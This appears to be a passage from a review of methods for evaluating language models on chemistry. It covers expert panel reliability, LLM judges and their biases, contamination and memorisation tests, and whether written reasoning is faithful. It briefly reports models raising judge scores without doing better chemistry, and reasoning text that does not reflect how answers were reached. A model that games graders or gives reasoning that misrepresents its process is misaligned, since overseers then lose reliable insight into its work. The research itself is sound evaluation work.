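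Ratings can differ between groups of chemists even within the same speciality. On strategic value, the Lausanne group preferred the published steps, with a delta of −0.20, while the Arizona and Pittsburgh groups showed essentially no preference (+0.01 and +0.02). The Lausanne and Arizona groups both rated all 148 steps, so their disagreement can't be explained by differences in the material. A panel recruited only in Lausanne would have reported a definite human advantage that a panel recruited only in Arizona would not. All three groups also included some of the study's authors. Blinding limits the bias this can introduce, but an outside panel would be more convincing.

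A single rater can also affect the results. When Armstrong and colleagues excluded one particular chemist's ratings, the gap in elegance shrank from −0.09 to −0.03. The gap in strategic value remained no matter which rater they excluded.

The team measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Raters agreed least about elegance (0.13) and the overall score (0.17). Strategic value (0.24) and feasibility (0.23) did slightly better, but all four values count as poor. Averaging several raters helps. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is roughly

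*kα* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*α*)

With about seven ratings per step, the average rating has a reliability of 0.69 for strategic value and 0.51 for elegance. Reaching 0.8, the level Kinnear and colleagues recommend for comparative judgement, would take about 13 raters per step for strategic value and 27 for elegance. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because alpha falls when some chemists are stricter than others, and those differences largely cancel out in the comparison when each rater scores steps from both sources.

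Weak agreement among chemists extends beyond this panel. *An Expert-Augmented Deep Learning Approach for Synthesis Route Evaluation* (2025) describes human evaluation of routes as often lacking consistency and reproducibility, and proposes a scoring model that incorporates expert knowledge. Such a model will give the same route the same score every time, but if its experts come from one school of thought, it will consistently repeat that school's preferences.

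Adding raters can average out carelessness and luck, but not a real difference in values. An experiment can show whether a reaction gives the product, so when two chemists disagree about feasibility, at least one of them is wrong. Elegance has no such test, so two honest, well-informed chemists may give scores of 5 and 2. Yet the SynthEx raters agreed about feasibility no better than about strategic value, which is partly a matter of taste.

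A ranking by overall quality mixes the two kinds of disagreement, so the "correct" order depends partly on who was asked. If a panel splits evenly between two feasible routes, the most accurate label is a tie, and a system that picks either one is not wrong. Reporting the split for each pair and the judges' fields would let a reader separate the routes that nearly every chemist rejects from those that some chemists like less. Nearly every chemist rejects Answer A, while the choice between B and C depends on whether the chemist needs a few grams or a few thousand tons.

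## Can a language model replace the expert judge?

Developers often use a language model as the judge because panels of chemists are slow to assemble. OpenAI had GPT-5 grade the FrontierScience answers, and Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rate Rachel's routes. Researchers test whether such a judge can replace a chemist by giving both the same answers and comparing their verdicts.

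### ChemCrow, 2023

A language model judge did poorly in an early test of this kind in chemistry. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) built ChemCrow, a system that connects GPT-4 to 18 tools, such as literature search and reaction-planning software. They gave ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 the same 14 tasks, including planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining mechanisms.

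In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, four expert chemists scored answers on correctness of the chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion, and chose the more satisfying answer in each pair. According to the supplement, the team hid the source of each answer by shuffling the order and adding a step that rewrote ChemCrow's output as an ordinary reply, because its usual format would have identified it. They also converted chemical names into drawings. A separate copy of GPT-4, prompted to act as a teacher, graded the same answers.

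The chemists preferred ChemCrow on all three scales, most clearly on the harder tasks. Plain GPT-4 did better only on easy ones, such as a synthesis of paracetamol, which it had probably memorised. But the GPT-4 judge gave plain GPT-4 the higher average.

One task asked for a synthesis of a known organocatalyst, a small organic molecule that speeds up reactions. ChemCrow proposed a single standard step. GPT-4 proposed a long route that used unnecessary protecting groups and didn't lead to the target. The judge still graded GPT-4 higher, writing that its answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". A grader who knows no chemistry would make the same mistake with answer A, the detailed ether procedure that mostly gives isobutene.

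The experiment was small. The chemists looked at drawn structures, which make an impossible or irrelevant molecule easy to spot, while GPT-4 read text. GPT-4 may have failed partly because it couldn't turn names into structures. A preference for its own writing is a less likely explanation, since GPT-4 also wrote ChemCrow's answers.

Bran and colleagues concluded that a model that doesn't understand a question well enough to answer it also lacks the information to evaluate answers to it. This was a fair conclusion about GPT-4 in 2023, but Bran's later work on Synthegy gives reasons to doubt it as a general rule.

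### How closely newer judges match experts

Synthegy relies on a model judge, so Bran and colleagues tested how well models judge single steps of a mechanism. They broke 12 reactions into elementary moves of two types, bond breaking and attack by a lone pair. For every correct move, they added five alternatives that the rules allowed.

The judge saw the reaction, the correct moves so far and one candidate for the next move, which it scored from 0 to 10. It succeeded only if it scored the correct move strictly higher than all five alternatives, so guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with success rates from 42% on the hardest reaction to 100% on three others, which works out to about 76% of all 82 moves. GPT-4o mini succeeded on about 28%.

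The test is easier than it looks. The alternatives only had to be legal, so some were probably easy to dismiss. The judge always received the correct history, so a mistake at one step couldn't affect the next. The longest mechanism had 14 moves, and Claude ranked the correct move first 79% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all 14 right in only about 4% of attempts (0.79¹⁴). The test also can't distinguish a one-step SN2 reaction from a two-step route through a cation, because its two types of move give the same list for both. It therefore couldn't catch Answer A's error, which was to claim that SN2 happens where it can't.

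Whole answers are harder to judge. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote between two models' answers. In the first phase, 102 researchers, all with at least two peer-reviewed publications, cast 13,204 votes. SciArena-Eval uses 2,000 of those votes, 500 from each of four broad disciplines, to test how often twelve models pick the answer that the researcher preferred. Guessing would match 50% of the votes. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1%, and the worst matched 57.5%. Chemistry is only a small part of the set and the judges date from 2025, so the result is more a warning about using models to judge scientific answers in general than a measurement of how well current models judge chemistry.

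*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, November 2026) comes closer to mechanistic chemistry. It had models work out which of 20 possible mechanisms a simulated catalyst followed. The models chose the starting concentrations for up to five experiments and wrote down their reasoning, which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 then graded from 0 to 2 on several skills. Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently graded 60 samples on two of the skills, without knowing which model had written them or how the judges had graded them.

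The team measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On predicting how the proposed experiment would turn out under each candidate mechanism, the two experts' grades correlated at 0.65. The model judges' average grade correlated with the two experts' grades at 0.59 and 0.72, so the judges agreed with a chemist about as well as another chemist did. On designing an experiment that would tell the candidates apart, the experts agreed with each other at 0.73, but the judges agreed with them at only 0.41 and 0.54. The margins of error overlap, so this gap may be smaller than it appears. A gap would make sense, though, because a grader can see from the text whether a prediction is specific, but judging a design requires working out what the experiment would show.

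Kuroki and colleagues also found that a model can get higher scores from the judges without doing better chemistry. When they told nine models to go through the skills one by one, the prediction scores of all nine went up. But the share of mechanisms the models identified correctly changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

Judges do somewhat better when they only have to check for particular statements. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used RiceChem, which contains students' answers to four college chemistry exam questions, graded by teaching assistants against yes-or-no criteria. On 819 of these decisions, three inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) agreed with the teaching assistants 76% to 79% of the time. Jev, a cheaper kind of model that returns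 only the probability of each permitted verdict, agreed with them on 81%. Some of the disagreements may be the teaching assistants' errors, but a disagreement rate of about a fifth is high for a task that mostly involves finding a point in an answer of about 120 words.

Language-model judges can also be lenient towards particular models. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (January 2026) compared human and model ratings of answers to 250 questions on a five-point scale. On questions from outside the paper's own test set, people rated GPT-4o's answers more than a point lower than the judge did. On the paper's own questions, the judge was slightly stricter than people. A judge that is generous mainly to GPT-4o could move it up several places in a ranking, whereas equal generosity to all models would leave the order unchanged.

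### Experts set the ceiling

A judge can't match every expert if the experts don't match one another. In SciArena, a second expert from a closely related field agreed with the first 82% of the time. Suppose that each pair has a better answer and that each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.82

which gives *p* = 0.9. Even a perfect judge would then match only 90% of the votes, because the experts themselves would pick the worse answer 10% of the time. A judge that picks the better answer with probability *q* matches a vote with probability 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). Setting this to 0.651 gives a *q* of about 0.69, so the best judge would have picked the better answer 69% of the time, compared with 90% for an expert.

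This estimate is rough because Zhao and colleagues measured expert agreement on a separate sample of 400 votes and left ties out of SciArena-Eval. Experts may also share a bias, in which case "better" in this calculation only means the answer that experts tend to choose. But the estimate shows why any figure for a judge, including the 71.2% that EPFL reports for Synthegy, has to be reported with the agreement among experts.

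Agreement between a model judge and an expert can also be higher than agreement between two experts. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had models and professionals grade answers to law and finance questions with yes-or-no rubrics. The table shows their results beside those of the two scientific tests. The PRBench figures are Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so the rows are not comparable.

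| Test | Judge with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|
| SciArena-Eval, choosing between two answers | 65.1% | 82% |
| Kuroki and colleagues, predictions | 0.59 and 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Kuroki and colleagues, experiment design | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.73 |
| PRBench, GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.605 | 0.589 |

A score like GPT-4.1's doesn't show that it is a better lawyer than the human lawyers. Each expert's grades contain personal quirks, so a judge whose grades are close to the average of many experts will agree with each of them slightly more than they agree with each other. Such a judge could still be wrong whenever most of the experts are.

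Agreement with experts is better evidence that a judge is accurate when the experts know the topic well. The specialist who took the ChemExplain test was wrong more often than right outside his own field, and a judge that agreed perfectly with him there would be too. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of judges for long research answers, had experts write five questions each on topics they knew well and then judge the answers to their own questions. This costs more than assigning questions at random, but it makes the experts' judgments more reliable.

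### Order, length, style and family

Model judges often prefer an answer because of the order in which the answers appear. Sourav, He and colleagues (2026), in *Matter to Mechanism*, measured this with a benchmark of 2,645 problems in materials science, mostly about batteries. For each problem, an AI system must propose a fix and explain the mechanism behind it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of systems on 50 problems per pair and saw every pair of answers in both orders. On average, 23.6% of verdicts changed when the order was reversed.

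The standard remedy is the one in *Open Rubric System*, which records a tie when the two orders give different verdicts. Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 chemistry questions with X's answer always first, and X wins 60. On the Elo scale that would be a lead of 70 points. The judge then sees the same pairs with Y's answer first, and X wins only 46. Matching the two verdicts for each question gives this result:

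| The judge chose | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X both times | 41 | Win for X |
| Y both times | 35 | Win for Y |
| The first answer both times | 19 | Tie |
| The second answer both times | 5 | Tie |

Counting a tie as half a win, X scores 41 + 12 = 53 out of 100. That is a lead of about 21 Elo points, which is too small to be reliable with 100 questions. Most of X's original lead came from going first. The 24 ties in the last two rows split 19 to 5, which indicates that the judge prefers the first answer. If it were merely inconsistent, the ties would split roughly evenly, and repeating each comparison would help as much as swapping the order. The researchers who voted on SciArena showed little sign of this preference, choosing the first answer 6,041 times and the second 6,242 times.

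Swapping the order of the answers only removes errors that depend on order. A judge that prefers the polished answer A to the correct answer C in both orders is consistently wrong.

Judges also differ in how readily they declare a tie. The two Gemini judges agreed on only 32% of cases, but much of their disagreement is probably about how much better one answer must be to count as the winner. In one set of 50 comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 36 ties and Gemini 2.5 Flash called 5. Even if they had never picked opposite winners, they could have agreed on at most 5 ties and 14 wins, or 38% of cases. Studies also score ties differently. SciArena-Eval leaves them out, while *LitReview Arena* (2026), which tests a judge on 500 expert-voted pairs of literature reviews, forces the judge to choose and gives it half credit where the experts were neutral. Results from the two aren't directly comparable,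 even if the judge is the same.

Length and style are harder to deal with, because a longer answer may really be better. The ChemCrow supplement says that existing model judges tend to favour wordier and more fluent answers, and lawyers in JudgmentBench seem to have had the same bias. To correct for length, Zhao and colleagues add a term for it to the Bradley–Terry model, so that a language model's chance of winning depends on both its strength and how much longer its answer is. The estimated strength then excludes the effect of length. That effect was 0.141 among SciArena's researchers, compared with 0.25 reported for Chatbot Arena's general public.

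Another remedy is to remove differences in format before judging. SciArena strips bold text and bullet points from the answers and puts citations into one style. *Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination* (2026) describes ChemJudge, a set of 471 chemistry questions scored only on how much a model makes up, because a judge's other scores might depend on format. This narrows what the benchmark measures but makes the result easier to trust.

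Sourav and colleagues tested how much empty writing could raise their automatic scores, which are separate from the two Gemini judges. They wrote 75 proposals that mostly repeated the terms of the problem. This raised the score for addressing the problem by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the score for specific mechanisms by the same amount, and the overall score fell. Repeating the question also affects the score for addressing the problem in ordinary answers. Solutions taken from published papers scored 0.11 on this measure, lower than every AI system's (0.16 to 0.26), probably because their writers had no reason to repeat the question.

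*Family bias* is a preference for answers from the same model or the same company. The evidence for it here is weak. In Kuroki and colleagues' study, the GPT judge graded GPT-5.4's reasoning 0.038 points higher than the Claude judge did, and Claude's reasoning 0.006 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 2. Both differences favour the judge's own model, but they are tiny. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging battery proposals, strongly preferred a chemistry-specific model to a Gemini system. Kuroki and colleagues leave out the scores that a judge gives its own model. This is easy to do, but it doesn't help if the judge and the model it grades learned the same mistake, such as Pearson's about answer B.

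### What helps a judge

A good reference answer is often the most effective aid to a judge. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of judges for writing tasks, had 36 trained annotators rate the texts, then removed parts of the judge's instructions to see which mattered. The reference mattered most, improving the judge's performance by 36% on one type of task. In the Synthegy test, a written description of the mechanism helped the weaker judges most. But a judge with a reference, such as ChemInsight's, may mark down sound answers that differ from it unless it is told to accept other routes.

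*Structure-checking tools* address the problem that misled GPT-4 in the ChemCrow study. Before the judge reads the answer, software can convert every name to a structure and check whether each step leads to the next. For answer A, a program can report that the bromine sits on a carbon with three carbon neighbours. The judge then only has to apply the rule that SN2 fails there, without working out the structure from the name.

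Answers that pass these checks can still contain errors for the judge to find. *ReTRACE* (2026), which describes a route-planning agent, has Claude Opus 5 read each route step by step and fail it if any step looks wrong. Longer sound routes are more likely to be rejected by mistake. If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps, it would reject 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of sound ten-step routes. ReTRACE therefore adds a second reading, in which the same judge starts afresh and argues as strongly as it can that the doubtful steps could work. The route fails only if this defence fails. The second reading can reverse a mistaken rejection, but it can't catch bad steps in routes that passed the first reading because it doesn't review them.

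Using *several judges* improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. In that case, a majority vote of three judges who were each right 78% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel of judges that was significantly more accurate than its best member, on RiceChem or on the eight other datasets they tested. On essays, conversations and similar non-chemistry material, the three ordinary model judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected from independent errors. More expensive models from the same companies made the same mistakes.

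Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. The two judges in the catalyst study ranked the ten models' experiment designs almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), but the experts' rankings correlated with the judges' at only 0.58 and 0.82. The experts graded far fewer samples, which explains some of the gap. Agreement is more informative when the task is easier. When Chen and colleagues had model judges from three companies rate the quality of ChemExplain's questions, all of them closely matched chemists. Agreement on a top grade also seems fairly reliable. In the 21 cases where both judges gave a design full marks, the two experts each gave an average of 1.95 out of 2.

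*Calibration* uses a sample of expert verdicts to improve or correct the judge. The simplest form puts graded examples in the judge's instructions. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes the grading software that Rao and Callison-Burch used, reports that five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on RiceChem from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 decisions and made 32 correct ones wrong, a net gain that is probably real but small.

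Calibration can also correct the final figure. Suppose a judge passes 60% of a model's answers. Chemists grade a sample and find that the judge passes 90% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. If *r* is the true share of good answers, then

0.60 = 0.90*r* + 0.40(1 − *r*)

and *r* is 40%. The judge had overstated the model's performance by half. The correction works only if the judge makes the same errors on new answers as on the sample. The polymer study suggests that leniency depends on which model wrote the answer, so each model needs its own sample. The sample also has to be varied. ReTRACE had a researcher check 274 steps by hand, but they came from routes to only six molecules.

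### Judging what it cannot solve

The rule Bran and colleagues proposed in 2023, that a model can't evaluate answers to a question it can't answer itself, is too strong. To answer the ether question, a model has to find a route that works and get every part of it right, but to reject answer A it only has to identify one bad step. Synthegy relies on this difference, since its language model only judges routes and moves that other software proposes.

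Some language models are not competent enough to act as judges. On one of the Synthegy reactions, GPT-4o mini ranked the right move first 5% of the time, below the 17% expected from guessing, partly because ties counted as failures. In the same study, most models also failed to judge routes of up to 50 reactions. They tended to discuss reactions in groups instead of one at a time, and so missed important details.

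If a model judge reports a carbon with five bonds, a chemist or a program can confirm it in seconds, whether or not the judge could have solved the problem. A report of no errors is harder to verify, because the judge may simply not have recognised them. This matters most for feasibility. Even the best model in the onepot test was only moderately better than chance at predicting whether a reaction had worked, so a model judge can't reliably tell a chemist which of two plausible routes will succeed.

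For now, the best use of a model judge is to reduce the number of answers that chemists have to read. ChemJudge relies on its model judge less than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the answers, doctoral researchers review the results blind, and the human verdict stands whenever the two differ. The benchmark also uses a different judge, DeepSeek-R1, when training models, so a model can't raise its final score just by fitting one judge's preferences. Human review is feasible for 471 questions but not for tens of thousands. With a larger set, chemists could read the comparisons in which the verdict changed with the order of the answers, about 240 in every 1,000 at the rate Sourav and colleagues measured. They would also need to read a random sample of the rest, because a judge misled by one answer will usually choose it in both orders.

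## Is the model reasoning or reciting a textbook?

A judge can confirm that an answer is right without knowing how the model produced it. Textbooks, lecture notes and exam sites describe the Williamson synthesis, so a model could write answer B, the one-line preparation of tert-butyl ethyl ether, from memory. A chemist with an unfamiliar target needs to know whether the model can also reason.

A correct answer doesn't show whether a model reasoned or recited a textbook rule, as one exam question illustrates. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026), a benchmark of 4,100 questions from Indian textbooks, entrance exams and quiz sites, includes a problem about heating 2-iodo-3,3-dimethylbutane with a bulky base. The molecule loses hydrogen and iodine and becomes an alkene. The stored answer is 3,3-dimethyl-1-butene, and the printed solution explains that bulky bases favour the less substituted alkene.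 That rule is standard, but it isn't the reason for this product. The base has to take a hydrogen from a carbon next to the one that carries the iodine, and only one of the two neighbouring carbons has any. A small strong base would therefore give the same alkene.

The reagent doesn't fit the rule either. It is tert-butanol, a weak base, so a chemist would probably expect the molecule to rearrange and give a different alkene, which is another of the options. A model that reasoned from the printed reagent could therefore be marked wrong. Baranwal and Vyas show one model's response, 3,3-dimethyl-2-butene, which would require a carbon with five bonds, so that model evidently hadn't checked the structure it named.

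### What a test can observe

A model recalls an answer when it reproduces text or patterns seen in training, and reasons when it works the answer out for the case at hand. A finished answer doesn't show which of these happened, so a test has to look at how answers change when the question changes. If a model works from the chemistry, its answer should stay the same when a change to the question doesn't affect the chemistry, and change correctly when it does. For example, ETBE, 2-ethoxy-2-methylpropane and CCOC(C)(C)C all refer to tert-butyl ethyl ether, so the model should give an equally sound plan for any of them. If the question replaces the tert-butyl group with something else, the right reagents may change too.

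A single correct answer, however well written, doesn't show whether the model reasoned or recalled a textbook, because textbooks also contain well-written explanations. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) make the same argument about economic forecasts in *The Memorization Problem*. If a model has already seen the real figures, an accurate forecast could come from skill or memory. The paper also reports that instructing models to respect a historical cutoff didn't stop them from recalling later data, so a grader can't rule out recall by telling a model not to use its memory.

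Chemists rely on recall too. When planning an ether synthesis, they don't work out afresh that tertiary halides resist SN2, and for a routine question a remembered procedure is usually quicker and safer than a new derivation. Recall fails when the remembered pattern doesn't fit the case, as when answer A applies the Williamson recipe to a tertiary halide. It is also a problem when people take a high score as evidence that a model can handle new problems. A model can also fail despite having the relevant knowledge, as GPT-5.4 did in most of the ChemExplain questions it got wrong.

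### Looking for contamination

One approach is to check for contamination, which means that test questions or their answers appear in the training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so researchers search public text collections or probe the model.

Baranwal and Vyas ran four probes with GPT-4o. They cut questions short to see whether the model would continue with the original wording, paraphrased them, altered their numbers or formulas, and wrote new questions on the same concepts. The probes flagged about 8% of ChemPro, or some 330 questions, as possibly exposed. A model that could solve 70% of the questions without prior exposure, and got every exposed one right, would score 0.92 × 70 + 8 = 72.4%. The extra 2.4 points hardly matter for judging whether the model knows school chemistry. But on ChemPro's hardest section, OpenAI's o1 scored 76% and its o1-mini 75%, and a difference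 of 2.4 points would be enough to reverse their order.

The 8% is only a rough figure. A model that completes a truncated question word for word has probably seen it, but the other probes are ambiguous. Baranwal and Vyas treat near-identical solutions to a question and its paraphrase as a sign of exposure, although a model that understood the question would also solve both the same way. They treat a small change in the solution to an altered question as a sign of understanding, although the right answer usually should change when the numbers do. They also argue that the entrance-exam questions resist memorisation because they take several steps, but a model can memorise a worked solution of any length, and Indian exam-preparation sites such as SATHEE publish answers to questions of this kind.

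Finding no contamination is also weak evidence that a model is clean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* and found that most did little better than random guessing on some reasoning models known to be contaminated.

Measured properties allow a sharper test. A model that understands how structure affects solubility may get the first digit of a published value right, but it would need to have memorized the value to get the second and third right reliably. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, asked nine versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 for published values without giving them any examples. They then counted how many of the answers that matched at one digit also matched at two. About 10% would do so by chance.

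| Values | First-digit matches that also match at two digits | Answers that match at three digits |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights | 99.9% | 95–100% |
| Boiling points listed on Wikipedia | 81.7% | 16–78% |
| Solubility (the ESOL dataset) | 10.8% | 0.33% |
| Antiviral potency, published after the models' training | 9.3% | 0.13% |

The first two rows show that the test detects memorised numbers. The models were probably not reciting values from ESOL, a set of solubilities public since 2004, because they did no better on it than on data they could not have seen.

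That result didn't hold for newer models. In September 2026, Busch, Tacke and colleagues reported in *Molecular Déjà Vu* that on five of 12 sets of molecular data, more than half of the 22 leading models they tested retrieved published values. In the same experiments, retrieval was 89% more frequent at the higher of two reasoning settings than at the lower. Longer thinking evidently helps a model remember as well as work things out, so a higher score at a higher setting doesn't prove better reasoning.

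In October the group returned to ESOL with seven current models. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) flagged six of the seven for recall, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37% of the published values to three figures. The team then separated 63 molecules whose values at least one model had recalled from 50 whose values none had recalled. For the four models that recalled most, the typical error on the 50 unrecalled molecules was 1.9 to 2.4 times the error on the other 63.

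Some of that gap may exist because the recalled molecules are easier to predict. The team controlled for this with TabPFN, a statistical program that learned only from the example molecules and had no access to published values. Its error was also larger on the second group, but only by a factor of 1.3, compared with roughly 2 for the language model. The difference between these two factors is therefore a better estimate of the effect of recall, although the groups are small.

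Recall also changed how the models responded to extra examples. Sonnet 5.5's typical error on ESOL was 0.30 (in the logarithm of solubility) with 30 example molecules and 0.29 with 976, while TabPFN's fell from 0.97 to 0.51. But an error that barely changes with more examples doesn't prove recall on its own, because the one model the test didn't flag showed the same pattern.

On three other datasets, Busch and colleagues found no sign of retrieval, and the models still did well. With 30 examples, Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate than every conventional method on all three. For lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fatty substances rather than water, its error was about half of TabPFN's (0.60 against 1.17). The models evidently learned how structure affects such properties without memorizing these particular values. What they learned could be anything from chemical understanding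 to partial memorization of many similar molecules, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Questions without a published answer

A model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist when its training ended, so SynthEx's developers compared its plans with syntheses published after the underlying model's stated training cutoff. This check stops working once newer models may have seen the answers. The antiviral data, released in early 2025, came after the training cutoffs of the models in the blinding study. By October 2026 the data was more than a year old, and Busch and colleagues instead searched seven public text collections for the test molecules. They found none, but the companies' own training data may differ from those collections.

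A new paper can also describe a new molecule made with decades-old reactions, and a model that remembers those reactions may need to reason very little. URSA-expert-2026 uses invented molecules instead, but if scores drop, it may be because the new molecules are harder, not because they are unfamiliar.

*Private laboratory data* rules out more kinds of recall because the outcomes are unpublished. On onepot-Bench 0, which uses such data, even the best model did only moderately better than guessing. But outsiders can't check private results, a laboratory has data only on the reactions it chooses to run, and each test sends the questions to the company that runs the model.

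A model won't necessarily have memorized a problem just because it was published. FukuyamaBench's problems come from a printed workbook, but Dang and colleagues say that every model they tested left its graduate-level and research-level sets largely unsolved. Contamination is a minor worry when scores are that close to zero.

*Computed questions* avoid the shortage of new data, because a program can generate as many as researchers need and calculate the answers. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,111 questions about 849 molecules. Some ask for a count, such as how many branch points a molecule has. Others ask for positions, such as which atoms are the branch points. Tert-butyl ethyl ether, written CCOC(C)(C)C, has one branch point, the fourth atom in the string. A third type asks the model to write a molecule that meets given conditions.

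Pairing each counting question with one about positions tests for shortcuts. A model could guess that a molecule has one branch point because most small molecules have few, but it has to find the branch point to say that it is the fourth atom. Among 38 models with downloadable weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did best, with 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on positions. The best model trained specially for chemistry scored 8.7% overall. Across the top models, about 80% of the features were equally solvable in both forms, so most correct counts probably came from finding the right atoms.

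Bartmann and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, which now do very well on simple structural questions. In the onepot study, Claude Opus 5 got nearly all of the single-molecule questions right but was much less reliable on reaction outcomes. Explaining a mechanism requires reading structures correctly, but that is only a small part of the task. Questions with computed answers can't test much beyond structure reading, because no program can calculate the one correct explanation of a reaction.

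### Disguising the molecule

Researchers can also change how a question is written without changing its meaning. Nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, is usually written as NC(=O)c1cccnc1 in SMILES. It can also be written as c1(cccnc1)C(N)=O, which starts from a different atom, or NC(=O)C1=CC=CN=C1, which spells out the double bonds in the ring. Software reads all three as the same molecule. When Bartmann and colleagues rewrote their questions in ways like these, accuracy fell for all ten of the best models and for every kind of rewriting. They conclude that the models rely heavily on familiar text patterns.

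The drop shows that the models' grasp of a structure depends partly on how its string is written, which is a problem for a chemist who pastes in a string from unfamiliar software. But this isn't the same as reciting answers. A program generated the questions, so few of the answers can have appeared in print. An unusual string is also harder to read, much as a familiar molecule is harder to recognise when drawn upside down.

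The blinding study disguised its questions more heavily. Busch and colleagues gave each model 1,000 example molecules with measured values and asked it to predict the values of others. They then removed information in stages, first replacing the property's name with "molecular property" and later "sample property". Next they flipped and rescaled the values, and finally they swapped every symbol in the SMILES strings for an arbitrary one, which left the model with only meaningless strings and numbers.

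The correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions and the measurements fell from 0.72 in the undisguised version to 0.35 in the fully disguised one for lipophilicity, but only from 0.96 to 0.92 for solubility. These results don't establish that the model recited lipophilicity values or that it reasoned about solubility. The digit test had found no memorised lipophilicity values, so the disguise probably stopped the model from using general chemical knowledge. A chemist would also do worse with scrambled strings. In the fully disguised version, a simple regression that only counted the characters in each string did about as well as any language model, so a high score there doesn't require any chemistry.

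Prior knowledge can also make a model's predictions worse. On a set of calculated energies, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation rose from about 0.06 with everything visible to 0.44 with everything disguised. Busch and colleagues suspect that the model had misleading associations with the task and that the disguise removed them. Strong models can sometimes see through a partial disguise. A model that had memorised a property and saw enough examples could work out which property the upside-down numbers came from.

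*Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* reports a similar test with molecular weight. Seven models predicted raw weights almost perfectly but did worse when the targets were a nonlinear function of the weight, while conventional statistical methods held up better. The models had apparently used shortcuts. Busch and colleagues mention that one possibility is counting the pieces of text in a SMILES string, since longer strings generally mean heavier molecules. But some of the drop may come from the extra arithmetic that a transformed target requires.

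### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached the answer. In chemistry, researchers can check parts of it against the molecule. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, tested four reasoning models with downloadable weights, three of them specialised for chemistry. Their software checked whether each functional group a model mentioned appeared in the question, the model's answer or, where there was one, the reference answer. They counted a group as made up if it appeared in none of these.

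In one task, a model is given a description of a molecule and has to write the molecule. The chemistry model Chem-R answered 3,300 of these questions.

| | No invented group | At least one invented group |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 28% | 13% |
| Wrong answer | 37% | 22% |

The reasoning included an invented group in about 31% of the right answers and about 37% of the wrong ones, so checking for such errors would barely help a grader guess whether an answer was right. In one case, Chem-R wrote about nitrogen atoms while working out a molecule that contains no nitrogen, and still gave the correct structure.

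Li and colleagues next tested whether the statements about functional groups affected the models' answers, and found that they mostly did not. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed the functional groups named in its written reasoning to wrong ones, and had it answer again. They also made the same kind of change in the question itself. In 669 Chem-R cases where they could compare the two changes, changing the reasoning spoiled 5% of the answers and changing the question spoiled 41%. Across three models and two groups of tasks, the ranges were 1–11% for changes to the reasoning and 16–78% for changes to the question.

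Other parts of the reasoning did affect the answers. When the team replaced the entire reasoning with text about a different molecule, about 30% of previously correct answers changed. Chem-R often drafts pieces of SMILES in its reasoning, and replacing such a draft with a wrong structure spoiled 11.4% of answers, twice the effect of changing the named groups. Li and colleagues compare the text to a scratchpad, because the model uses some of what it writes, but the readable explanation around the useful parts can be false.

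This explains an apparent conflict with older results, since written steps can improve an answer and read well without accurately describing how the model reached it. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), which introduced ether0, one of the four models, compared a version trained with written reasoning against one trained on the same data without it. The reasoning version did better on most tasks, and expert chemists judged its reasoning generally coherent.

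The largest of the study's four models has only 24 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models have. The software recognises only functional groups, ring systems and similar structural claims, so it can't assess an argument about why a step happens. An explanation of a mechanism may well influence the answer more than a passing mention of an amide.

*From Answers to States* tested larger models, asking eight leading ones to fill in a fixed sequence of steps that software could check. One task was to decide whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule. On average, the models answered 86.9% of these questions correctly, but every step matched the reference in only 29.9% of cases. Checks that need no reference, such as whether a structure is valid, gave almost the same rate, so disagreement with one preferred line of reasoning doesn't explain the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro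 came closest to getting both right, with 94% of answers and 61% of step sequences correct.

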